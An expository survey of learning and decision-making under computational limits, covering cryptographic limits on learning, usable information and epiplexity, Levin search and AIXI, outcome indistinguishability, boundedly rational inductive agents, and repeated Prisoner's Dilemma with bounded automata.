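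Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant meets certain conditions from a list of 20, and a learner who sees only approved applications wants to find out which conditions the bank requires. The learner can start by assuming that all 20 are required, then cross out any condition that an approved applicant failed to meet. The remaining list always includes every condition the bank requires, so the learner never accepts anyone the bank would reject. According to a formula by Valiant, about 4,900 approved applications give a 99% chance that the learner will wrongly reject at most 1% of the applicants the bank would approve. With 40 conditions, about 8,900 are enough.

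Suppose the rule is a cipher with a 128-bit secret key, and the learner has to predict one bit of each encrypted message. A key that errs more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of fitting m random examples. Even with 2¹²⁸ possible keys, 9,300 examples make it 99% likely that every key that still fits is at least 99% accurate. The learner needs few examples but has no feasible way to find a key that fits them. Valiant pointed out that if good ciphers exist, some rules that are easy to compute are impossible to learn quickly.

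*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) extended this argument to much simpler rules. If Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages to her but keeps the decoding key secret, an eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages, and each one provides an example of the decoding rule. A fast method for learning such rules would therefore let the eavesdropper read Alice's messages. Kearns and Valiant proved that if problems such as factoring certain large numbers are intractable, no fast method can learn to predict even slightly better than chance for all Boolean formulas of moderate length, or for a simplified kind of neural network.

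Their result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, which is important because the form can greatly affect how hard a rule is to learn. Learning rules such as "A and B, or C and D" is NP-hard if the answer must have the same form. But this rule is equivalent to four conditions that must all hold: "A or C", "A or D", "B or C" and "B or D". A learner can find conditions like these quickly by crossing out the ones that fail, as with the bank.

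The impossibility results show that having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a learner can use them. They cover whole classes of rules and every distribution of examples, so they don't show that any particular network will fail on speech or images. A teacher can help a learner succeed when examples alone aren't enough. Eve, for example, could decode everything if Alice gave her the key. Valiant suggested that if few kinds of rules are learnable, a teacher has to break complicated concepts into simpler ones and put those in order.

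### Information that a predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure the information in data by how much it helps a restricted set of predictors. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 2 for a probability of 0.25. The usable information from X to Y, for a set V of predictors, is

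I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can achieve with it. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. It is never negative, because the definition requires that predictors be able to ignore X.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Y is whether they match. Each predictor in V can look at only one coin, which reveals nothing about a match, so its best prediction gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its log loss is 1 bit with or without the coins, so the usable information is 0, although Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit. If a helper looks at both coins and replaces one with a card that says "match" or "differ", a predictor can read the card and have zero loss. The usable information rises to 1 bit, although the card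 only restates what the two coins already showed.

Shannon's measure can't rise in this way, because no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y, a theorem called the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages, which contain as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans before decryption as after it, but are useful to a reader only after it. They see the same benefit when a neural network turns an image's pixels into features that make the image's subject easier to predict.

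Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. Two large primes make it easy to predict their product, but the product is little help in predicting the primes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that linear predictors may be unable to use data that encode the answer in a highly nonlinear way. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and Y is X², the best straight line for predicting Y from X is flat, so X is useless to a linear predictor unless it is squared first.

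Researchers can estimate usable information reliably from samples if V isn't too complex, whereas Shannon's measure is hard to estimate for data with many variables. The error in estimating usable information is typically proportional to one over the square root of the sample size.

The measure depends heavily on the choice of V, though. If V contains every fast program, it contains the one with the cipher's key built in. The encrypted messages then count as usable, although nobody could find that program. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that the definition of usable information limits the time for making a prediction but not the time for finding the predictor. They also want to measure how much a learner has to absorb from the data, as well as how uncertain it remains afterwards.

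### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and draw samples from them, within a time limit T. They choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected loss. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with that time limit can extract. The best program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

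Suppose the data set is a million bits long and three programs run within the limit:

| Program | Length | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the common patterns | 5,000 | 700,000 | 705,000 |
| Also uses many rare patterns | 50,000 | 690,000 | 740,000 |

The program that uses only the common patterns has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. No fast program can predict the output of a secure generator with a random seed noticeably better than by treating every bit as a coin toss. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. A slow program could run the generator on every seed and reduce the expected loss to 128 bits.

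The generator's computation creates apparent randomness but no structure. To find out whether computation can also create structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its random starting state, using three rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned to predict the row, and under rule 30 they made no progress, so both rules produced little epiplexity. Under rule 54 the models kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

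The order of the data can also matter. By Shannon's measure, the total information in a chess game is the same whether one reads the moves or the final position first. Models trained to predict the final position first and then the moves showed higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they were about as good at chess puzzles as models trained in the usual order and clearly better at judging who was ahead. Finzi and colleagues think that working out the moves from the position forced the models to represent the board in more detail.

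A learner may even need more structure than the process that produced the data. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. Similarly, a learner with little computation may need a longer program than one with more. Under rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly had to learn the patterns that move across the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, models did better by working out every intermediate row. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the short exact rule.

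### How well can one measure epiplexity?

Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss on each new piece of data exceeds the final loss. If the losses are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost immediately.

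They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. Their more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a "student" network with examples generated by a "teacher" network, and typically takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little computation and could directly guide a network's training.

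Of the kinds of data Finzi and colleagues compared, text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values. The ranking fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks, but a comparison of a few kinds of data can't show that epiplexity is the reason. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

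The theory is also less complete than the experiments suggest. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that logarithm is only about 20, far below their estimates for real data. Their formal definition also shares part of the weakness they find in usable information. If a single fixed key encrypts a large data set, the best program can contain the key, which adds 128 bits to its length, and the definition doesn't count the time needed to find it. Their estimates avoid this problem because they include training time.

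### Searching through every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are quick to check. Levin search runs all programs side by side and checks their outputs. Each program's share of the time halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. No program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.

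If a program of l bits would find and check a solution in t steps, Levin search needs about 2ˡ × t steps. For a 20-bit program, the factor 2ˡ is about a million, so a solution that the program would find in one second takes Levin search about 12 days. For a 40-bit program, it takes about 35,000 years. Useful programs are often much longer, and for a program of one kilobyte (8,000 bits), the factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

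These factors don't grow with the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as any method, apart from a constant factor. If P = NP, it already finds a solution in polynomial time for every instance of an NP problem that has one. But the constant makes it impractical. Asymptotic bounded optimality can have the same weakness.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, proposed in 2000, extends the search from single problems to an agent that acts over time. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry this out. AIXI relies on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses a prior that nobody can compute. MacFie argues that such a prior can't be the right trade-off between quality and efficiency.

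Hutter therefore also described AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program recommends an action and estimates the reward from following its recommendations. AIXItl first searches for proofs, up to a certain length, that a program never overestimates this reward. At each decision it runs all the programs that have such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, AIXItl could follow a bad program just because its estimate was inflated.

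AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits whose estimates have a short proof of soundness. The guarantee doesn't cover a good program whose estimates are sound but lack such a proof. Each decision takes roughly 2ˡ × t steps, in addition to the initial search for proofs. If programs can be 1,000 bits long and run for one second, a decision can take about 10³⁰¹ seconds.

The standard of comparison is also open to question. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can undermine AIXI's claims to optimality. Practical versions of AIXI have to consider far fewer hypotheses. One, by Joel Veness and colleagues, had some success at a form of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

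### Predictions that no efficient test can fault

A learner that can't find the true rule may still be able to make predictions that nobody with limited computation can show to be wrong. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for predictions about individuals, such as a 70% chance that a patient will survive for five years. The patient either survives or doesn't, so one outcome can't show whether 70% was right.

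They imagine a medical board that receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a simulated draw, in which the patient survives with the predicted probability. The board applies a test A that returns 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a set of tests and a margin ε, if every test in the set satisfies

|Pr[A = 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A = 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε.

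Suppose half of the patients are women, and 90% of the women and 50% of the men survive. A predictor that gives every patient a 0.7 chance of survival matches the overall survival rate. But a test that returns 1 for women who survived will return 1 on 45% of real cases and only 35% of simulated ones. That gap of 10 percentage points means the predictor fails if ε is 0.05, while a predictor that gives women 0.9 and men 0.5 passes.

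Suppose a hidden rule determines exactly which half of a population survives, and no efficient test can tell the two halves apart. A predictor that gives everyone a 0.5 chance of survival then passes every efficient test. The same reasoning supports a credence of 0.5 that a remote binary digit of pi is 1. In logical induction, fast traders play a similar role to these tests, but their corrections may take any length of time, whereas Dwork and colleagues work with a fixed margin of error.

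To build such a predictor, one starts with any predictor and looks for a test that it fails. The failed test shows how to adjust the predictions, and each adjustment brings them closer, on average, to the true probabilities. The process therefore ends after a number of rounds proportional to at most 1/ε². How large the predictor becomes depends on what the tests can use:

| What the tests can use | Size of predictor that is enough |
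|---|---|
| The patient's file and the outcome | Proportional to the size of the tests, divided by ε² |
| Also the prediction for that patient | The same |
| Also the predictions for any other patients | Exponential in 1/ε² |
| Also the predictor's code | Doubly exponential in 1/ε² |

When the only prediction a test can use is the patient's own, passing the tests is closely related to being well calibrated within many groups at once. For example, among women given a 0.9 chance of survival, about 90% should survive.

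Tests that can query the predictor about other patients are much more powerful because they can use its answers in their own calculations. Suppose survival in one group depends on a fairly hard calculation, so a predictor that passes must be able to do it. A simple test can use the predictor's answers for that group to check a harder calculation for a second group, use those answers to check an even harder one for a third, and so on. Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about hard problems, that in some cases no efficient predictor can pass every such test, even though each test is efficient. They conclude that people who audit risk scores, such as those used in criminal courts, should be able to query the algorithm and not just see its past predictions.

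A predictor can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, if a secret key determines who survives, a predictor that gives everyone 0.5 can pass, though anyone with the key could do far better. The guarantee covers only the chosen tests and the population that supplied the data, so a hospital that starts admitting different patients can't rely on it.

Within those limits, the guarantee is useful for decisions. Suppose a farmer leaves hay outside whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 0.2, and the forecasts imply that rain will fall on the hay on 4% of days. Checking whether the hay was outside when it rained is a quick test. If the forecasts pass it with ε = 0.01, the hay will get wet on between 3% and 5% of days. The farmer can therefore trust the forecasts' estimate of this risk, even though a forecaster with more computation might predict exactly which days will be wet.

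## Learning to choose when the answer cannot be computed

A farmer can check every rain forecast, because they see whether it rained no matter what they did with the hay. Most choices give less feedback. Someone who turns down a job never finds out how it would have gone, so they may never correct a mistaken belief about it.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this can happen even to an agent whose credences come from a logical inductor. The agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10 and takes whichever it expects to pay more. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. This makes the $10 look worthless, so the agent takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the bet is called off and everyone gets their money back, so the trader can make the same bet in the next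 round. The agent can take the $5 forever, and its credences still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

One remedy is to have the agent occasionally pick an option at random, so that the trader sometimes loses the bet. But a random act could be disastrous. Random choices can also mislead the agent when its reward depends on a prediction of what it will do. Suppose the agent also gets a much larger reward when the market predicts that it will take the $5. It would do best by almost always taking the $5. But the market can't foresee the random choices, so they don't affect the prediction, and in those rounds the $10 always pays $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and misses the large reward.

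### An offer that depends on the agent's program

The value of an option can also depend directly on how the agent reasons. In the simplified adversarial offer of Oesterheld and colleagues, the first option pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent knows the value of both options and always takes the better one:

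1. If the second option is worth 1, the agent takes it. But then its program hasn't picked the first option, so the second is worth 0.
2. If the second option is worth 0, the agent takes the first. But then its program has picked the first option, so the second is worth 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. More computation wouldn't help, because the contradiction comes from assuming that the agent knows every answer, including what it will do.

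The offer simplifies one in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), where a buyer may purchase one of two boxes or neither. The simplified offer is artificial, but similar situations arise in games, where each player's best move can depend on what the other expects them to do.

An agent could avoid the contradiction by tossing a coin whose outcome can't affect the offer. Both options would then be worth 1/2 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomize like this, but they don't want a theory of choice to depend on it.

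### Promises and records

The theory evaluates a whole series of choices. In each round t, the agent picks an option, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for a set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

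1. **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is at most 0 in the limit as T grows.
2. **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or the agent tests it in infinitely many rounds by taking the option it recommends. In the second case, the hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, must fall without bound as the rejections continue.

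The set usually contains every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit. If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 but every test yields 0.5, its record falls by 0.4 each time, so the agent may keep rejecting it. If every test yields 0.9, its record stays at 0 and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it.

### The bet on pi again

Suppose that in round t, option A pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi and option B pays a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. Assume that half of these digits are 1s and that the agent can't predict them better than chance.

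| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always take B | 0.45 |
| Always take A | 0.50 |
| Take A when B pays 0.3, and B when it pays 0.6 | 0.55 |

The first condition alone hardly limits the agent. It could always take A and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which would be right on average.

Another hypothesis recommends B and promises exactly B's reward. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.3 and 0.6 in alternate rounds, and by the first condition the agent's rewards must average at least 0.45. Always taking B would still be acceptable.

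Another hypothesis recommends A and promises 0.49. It gains 0.01 per test on average, so its record rises without limit and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it. The same holds for hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimates can't stay below 0.5 in the limit. Together, the two conditions require average rewards of at least 0.55. The agent can earn that much only by taking the better of 0.5 and the sure payment in almost every round. If B always pays 0.6, as in the original bet, the agent learns to take B.

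The same reasoning works for the adversarial offer. A hypothesis can recommend the first option and promise 1/2, and the promise always holds, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the first in almost every round. The agent needs no belief about what the second option would have paid. In Garrabrant's example, with the rewards scaled to 0.5 and 1, a hypothesis can recommend the $10 and promise 1, and that promise also always holds, so the agent can't keep taking the $5.

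The promises are necessary because comparing average rewards can be misleading. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 in half of the rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in the other half. One policy always takes the larger reward. The other takes the smallest reward above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the larger reward. If the agent tests the first policy only in the low-reward rounds and the second only in the high-reward rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. If a hypothesis instead promises the larger reward in each round, the agent receives the promised amount whenever it tests that hypothesis.

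### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. According to *How to do conceptual research* (2024), based on an interview with Oesterheld, the idea began with asking how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory.

Each hypothesis has an account and bids either the reward it predicts or its whole balance, whichever is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. That hypothesis then pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round. The total of these allowances shrinks towards 0, but the sum each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit. A hypothesis that keeps overestimating its rewards therefore runs out of money, but can eventually afford another test.

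In their example, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the requirements of their proof. Suppose the agent keeps facing the adversarial offer. The first hypothesis on the list promises 1 for the second option, and another promises 1/2 for the first and can afford to bid it. The false hypothesis wins whenever its balance rises above 0.5, then loses everything. The two allowances give very different results:

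| Allowance | Tests of the false hypothesis in a million rounds | Rounds before the tenth hypothesis can bid 0.5 from its allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | Fewer than 30 | About 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1/(√n × i²) | About 4,000 | About 660 |

The criterion permits both the smaller and the larger allowance. With the smaller one, the agent wastes very few rounds on bad advice but may take far too long to try good advice. With the larger one, it tries new advice much sooner and still wastes less than half a percent of the rounds on this false hypothesis.

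Running the auction takes only slightly more time than computing the hypotheses. If computing a hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. But the agent can't stay within the hypotheses' time limit. If it could, some hypothesis within that limit could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, which violates the second condition.

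### What such an agent learns

Suppose that in every round some option is sure to give a reward of at least Lₜ, and that a fast method can identify this option and compute Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. So a BRIA that can always decline a set of bets and keep its money can't keep losing to Dutch books in the long run.

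The theorem also applies to the predictor who puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the subject to leave the visible $1,000. If she is never wrong, taking only the closed box guarantees the million, so a BRIA learns to do that, as an agent following evidential decision theory would.

Similar results hold for lotteries. If an option's payoffs are independent random draws and a fast method can compute their expected values, a BRIA almost surely averages at least as much as that option would. The same holds for pseudorandom payoffs if even a rule with as much computing time as the agent cannot predict them. Otherwise, the agent might happen to test the option mostly in rounds when its payoff is low.

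### When two such agents meet

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose they get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, and guarantees at least 0.2.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two BRIAs play each other repeatedly, each one's average reward is at least 0.2 in the limit. They also prove that for any mix of outcomes that gives both players an average reward above 0.2, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to playing it. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time, even though each considers only its reward in the current round.

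The proof constructs agents that cooperate in most rounds and estimate their reward at, say, 0.5. Occasionally, one player tests defection in a round where the other also defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 earns only 0.2 in that round, so its record falls by 0.8 at each test. Defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 1, because the other player cooperates.

This shows how permissive the criterion is. The players have to coordinate their tests so that defection always fails, and another pair of BRIAs could end up defecting almost all the time. The theorem describes where BRIAs can end up, but doesn't predict what two agents that each use the auction would do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether BRIAs' choices settle into an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

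*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that learners of a different kind converge to an approximate equilibrium. They repeatedly draw a possible environment at random according to their current credences and act as if it were the real one. The construction relies on an idealized oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents treat themselves as part of the world they are learning about, so their own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

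### Regret and worst cases

Many theories of learning aim to minimize regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned by choosing differently. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimizing regret can require an agent to earn less. In their example, the rewards depend on which option the agent is certain to take. If it is certain to take the first, it earns 0.75 but would have earned 1 from the second, so its regret is 0.25. If it is certain to take the second, both options are worth 0.25, so it has no regret but earns 0.5 less.

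*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach to environments that respond to the agent's policy. Its agent can leave some possibilities without assigned probabilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. For example, if one option gives a reward of 0.5 and another has an unknown average reward between 0.3 and 0.9, the agent chooses the first. This caution can lose reward, since the second option's average might have been 0.9. The agent also took only the closed box in the predictor's problem. The work is a proof of concept for problems with a few possible outcomes.

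### Later consequences and irreversible mistakes

A BRIA ignores how its choices affect later rounds. Suppose it can either take 0.4 today and 0.4 tomorrow, or invest today and receive 0 today and 1 tomorrow. An accurate hypothesis that recommends investing must estimate today's reward as 0, so the agent takes 0.4 on both days and receives a total of 0.8 instead of 1.

Letting hypotheses bid for whole plans creates a new problem, whether or not rivals can take a plan over. Suppose a plan will return either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, so its expected value is 0.5. If a rival can take the plan over for 0.5 after good news, the original bidder gets either 0.5 or 0.2, an average of 0.35, and will no longer bid 0.5. But if rivals can never take a plan over, a bad plan may block better ones.

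Endless testing is also dangerous if some mistakes are irreversible. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that eventually act optimally from whatever situation they are in, in any computable environment. If the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. This happens because the agent can never rule out that trying something once more would bring maximal rewards from then on, so it has to keep trying everything.

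A BRIA, by contrast, only has to test hypotheses that keep predicting higher rewards than it estimates itself. If every round includes a button that permanently ends all rewards, a BRIA that earns 0.6 per round will keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the button, so it must eventually test that hypothesis. Afterwards it can still meet the BRIA criterion by lowering its estimates towards 0. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) avoids such permanent losses by considering only environments in which the best long-run value remains achievable after any finite series of actions.

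A Bayesian agent can avoid the danger by stopping its tests. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. After a failed test in round 100, the agent assigns a probability of only 1/103 to the second action ever giving 1, so another test isn't worth the lost reward. A BRIA would keep testing and find out if the action started giving 1. Whether continued testing is an advantage depends on whether a failed test loses only half a point or can lose everything.

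Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. But this only moves the risk to the choice of mentor, who has to know which experiments to avoid.

### Long-run guarantees and fixed budgets

The BRIA criterion doesn't constrain any finite set of choices. An agent could take the digit of pi over a sure 0.6 a million times and still be a BRIA. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the related problem that the theory of logical inductors doesn't give useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks.

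Oesterheld and colleagues say this modesty is unavoidable. They claim, without proof, that no theory can specify the best way to use a fixed amount of computing on any given problem. The adversarial offer gives this some support, because it shows that no program does best on every problem. For any program P, let the first option pay 1/2, and let the second pay 1 if P picks the first and 0 if P picks the second. Whichever option P picks, a rival program that picks the other gets 1/2 more.

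The claim doesn't rule out a best program for a particular machine and a known range of problems, like the one Russell and Subramanian found for their mail sorter.

It also doesn't rule out guarantees over a fixed number of rounds. Suppose an agent can randomize independently and has 1,000 advisers, two options and a million rounds, with payoffs that don't depend on its choices. If it uses Exp4, a method Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, its expected total reward is at most about 5,300 below the best adviser's, or about 0.005 per round. The agent can still do poorly if all the advisers do, and the guarantee doesn't cover offers that depend on the agent's own program.

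## Games between players with limited computation

Limits on computation can help players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they repeat a known number of times. In the version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a player's payoffs in each round are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

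Suppose two players meet for exactly 100 rounds, and both know this. Neither can retaliate after round 100, so both defect in that round. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in round 99 will affect round 100, and they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Players with unlimited computation therefore get 100 points each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating.

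In experiments where people play the prisoners' dilemma a fixed number of times, they often cooperate, sometimes in every round. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains this by supposing that players are unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour. Another explanation is that players with limited computation can't carry out every strategy.

### Players that can't count to the last round

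Abraham Neyman took this approach in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), where the players are finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the current one and on the other player's move. For example, tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

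The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gains one point. An automaton needs 100 states to do this, because the other player cooperates every round and the automaton can count rounds only by changing its own state. If both automata must have fewer than 100 states but can have at least the two that tit for tat needs, neither player can gain by switching when both play tit for tat, and they cooperate throughout.

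Neyman's theorem, as restated in his *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also covers automata that can count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds, N, is large enough and each player's limit is between N¹ᐟᵏ and Nᵏ states, some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff within 1/k of the cooperative one. With k = 10, both players average at least 2.9 a round in such an equilibrium, even if their automata can have as many as N¹⁰ states.

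Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended this result in 1994. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* outline their proof, which uses strategies that fill the players' memories and leave no room for counting. In the opening rounds, each player's moves spell out a random "business card". After some rounds that even out the scores, the players repeatedly cooperate for a while and then play a sequence that combines both cards, to prove they remember the cards. A player who sees a mistake defects for the rest of the game.

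Suppose the cards are 10 moves long, the loop lasts 50 rounds and the game lasts 10,000. There are 1,024 possible cards, so an automaton needs about 51,200 states to remember the other player's card and keep its place in the loop. If the limit is only slightly higher than this, a player would have to forget roughly 200 cards to free the 10,000 or so states it needs to count rounds and defect safely in the last one against one particular card. It would gain one point against one card in 1,024, but anyone holding one of the forgotten cards would defect against it constantly.

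Very large automata can both remember the cards and count the rounds. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, constant defection is again the only equilibrium if both players have at least 2ᴺ⁻¹ states, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 rounds. Neyman shows that near-cooperation can survive if just one player's limit stays well below exponential size, even when the other player has a far larger automaton.

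Limited memory is a weak explanation of why people cooperate, because most people can count to 100 and nobody plays patterns of moves designed to exhaust an opponent's memory. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such patterns also fail when there is noise. If a player misreads a move in one round out of every thousand, permanent defection will begin after about 1,000 rounds on average. Modeling players as automata also exaggerates the difficulty of counting, since an ordinary program can count to a million with 20 bits of memory. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* reports a 2005 result that, if program length is limited instead, cooperation can survive in a finite game if and only if one player's strategy has a description substantially shorter than the number of rounds.

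### Limiting programs or charging for them

A player loses nothing by keeping unused states in an automaton within Neyman's limit. In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), by contrast, players prefer the automaton with fewer states when two automata earn the same average payoff.

The difference is clearest in an infinitely repeated game with the same payoffs as before. If players may use any finite automaton without penalty, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium and average 3 points a round. Neither player ever enters its defecting state, but having that state deters the other from defecting.

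Under Rubinstein's fee, each player can pay less by dropping the unused state. The remaining automaton always cooperates, so the other player can exploit it for 4 points a round. Rubinstein proves that if players can also replace their automata during the game, steady cooperation can't last. The players can instead defect forever, averaging 1 point each, or take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2 each if they alternate evenly.

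Taking turns works because the players carry out their threats using states they need anyway. When it is a player's turn to defect, its automaton keeps defecting until the other player cooperates, and only then takes its turn to cooperate. A player who refuses to cooperate on its turn therefore gets 1 point a round instead of averaging 2.

Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that people let decline when they don't use them regularly. But his result depends on how the model penalizes memory. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can randomize among automata, equilibria can again produce the full range of payoffs, including those from cooperation.

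### Machine games

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) generalize models in which computation lowers a player's utility. In a machine game, each player chooses a program, which receives the player's private information and returns an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each program and input, such as the program's running time, memory use or length. A player's utility can depend on everyone's actions and on the complexity of everyone's computations. The players are in equilibrium if none could expect to gain by switching to another program.

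In their simplest example, one player sees a random odd number of about 100 binary digits and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer. But suppose every method of testing the number takes long enough to lower the player's payoff by $2, so that testing earns nothing overall. Since about one in 35 of these numbers is prime, always saying "not prime" loses about $27 on average. The best program therefore passes every time, without looking at the number, and earns $1.

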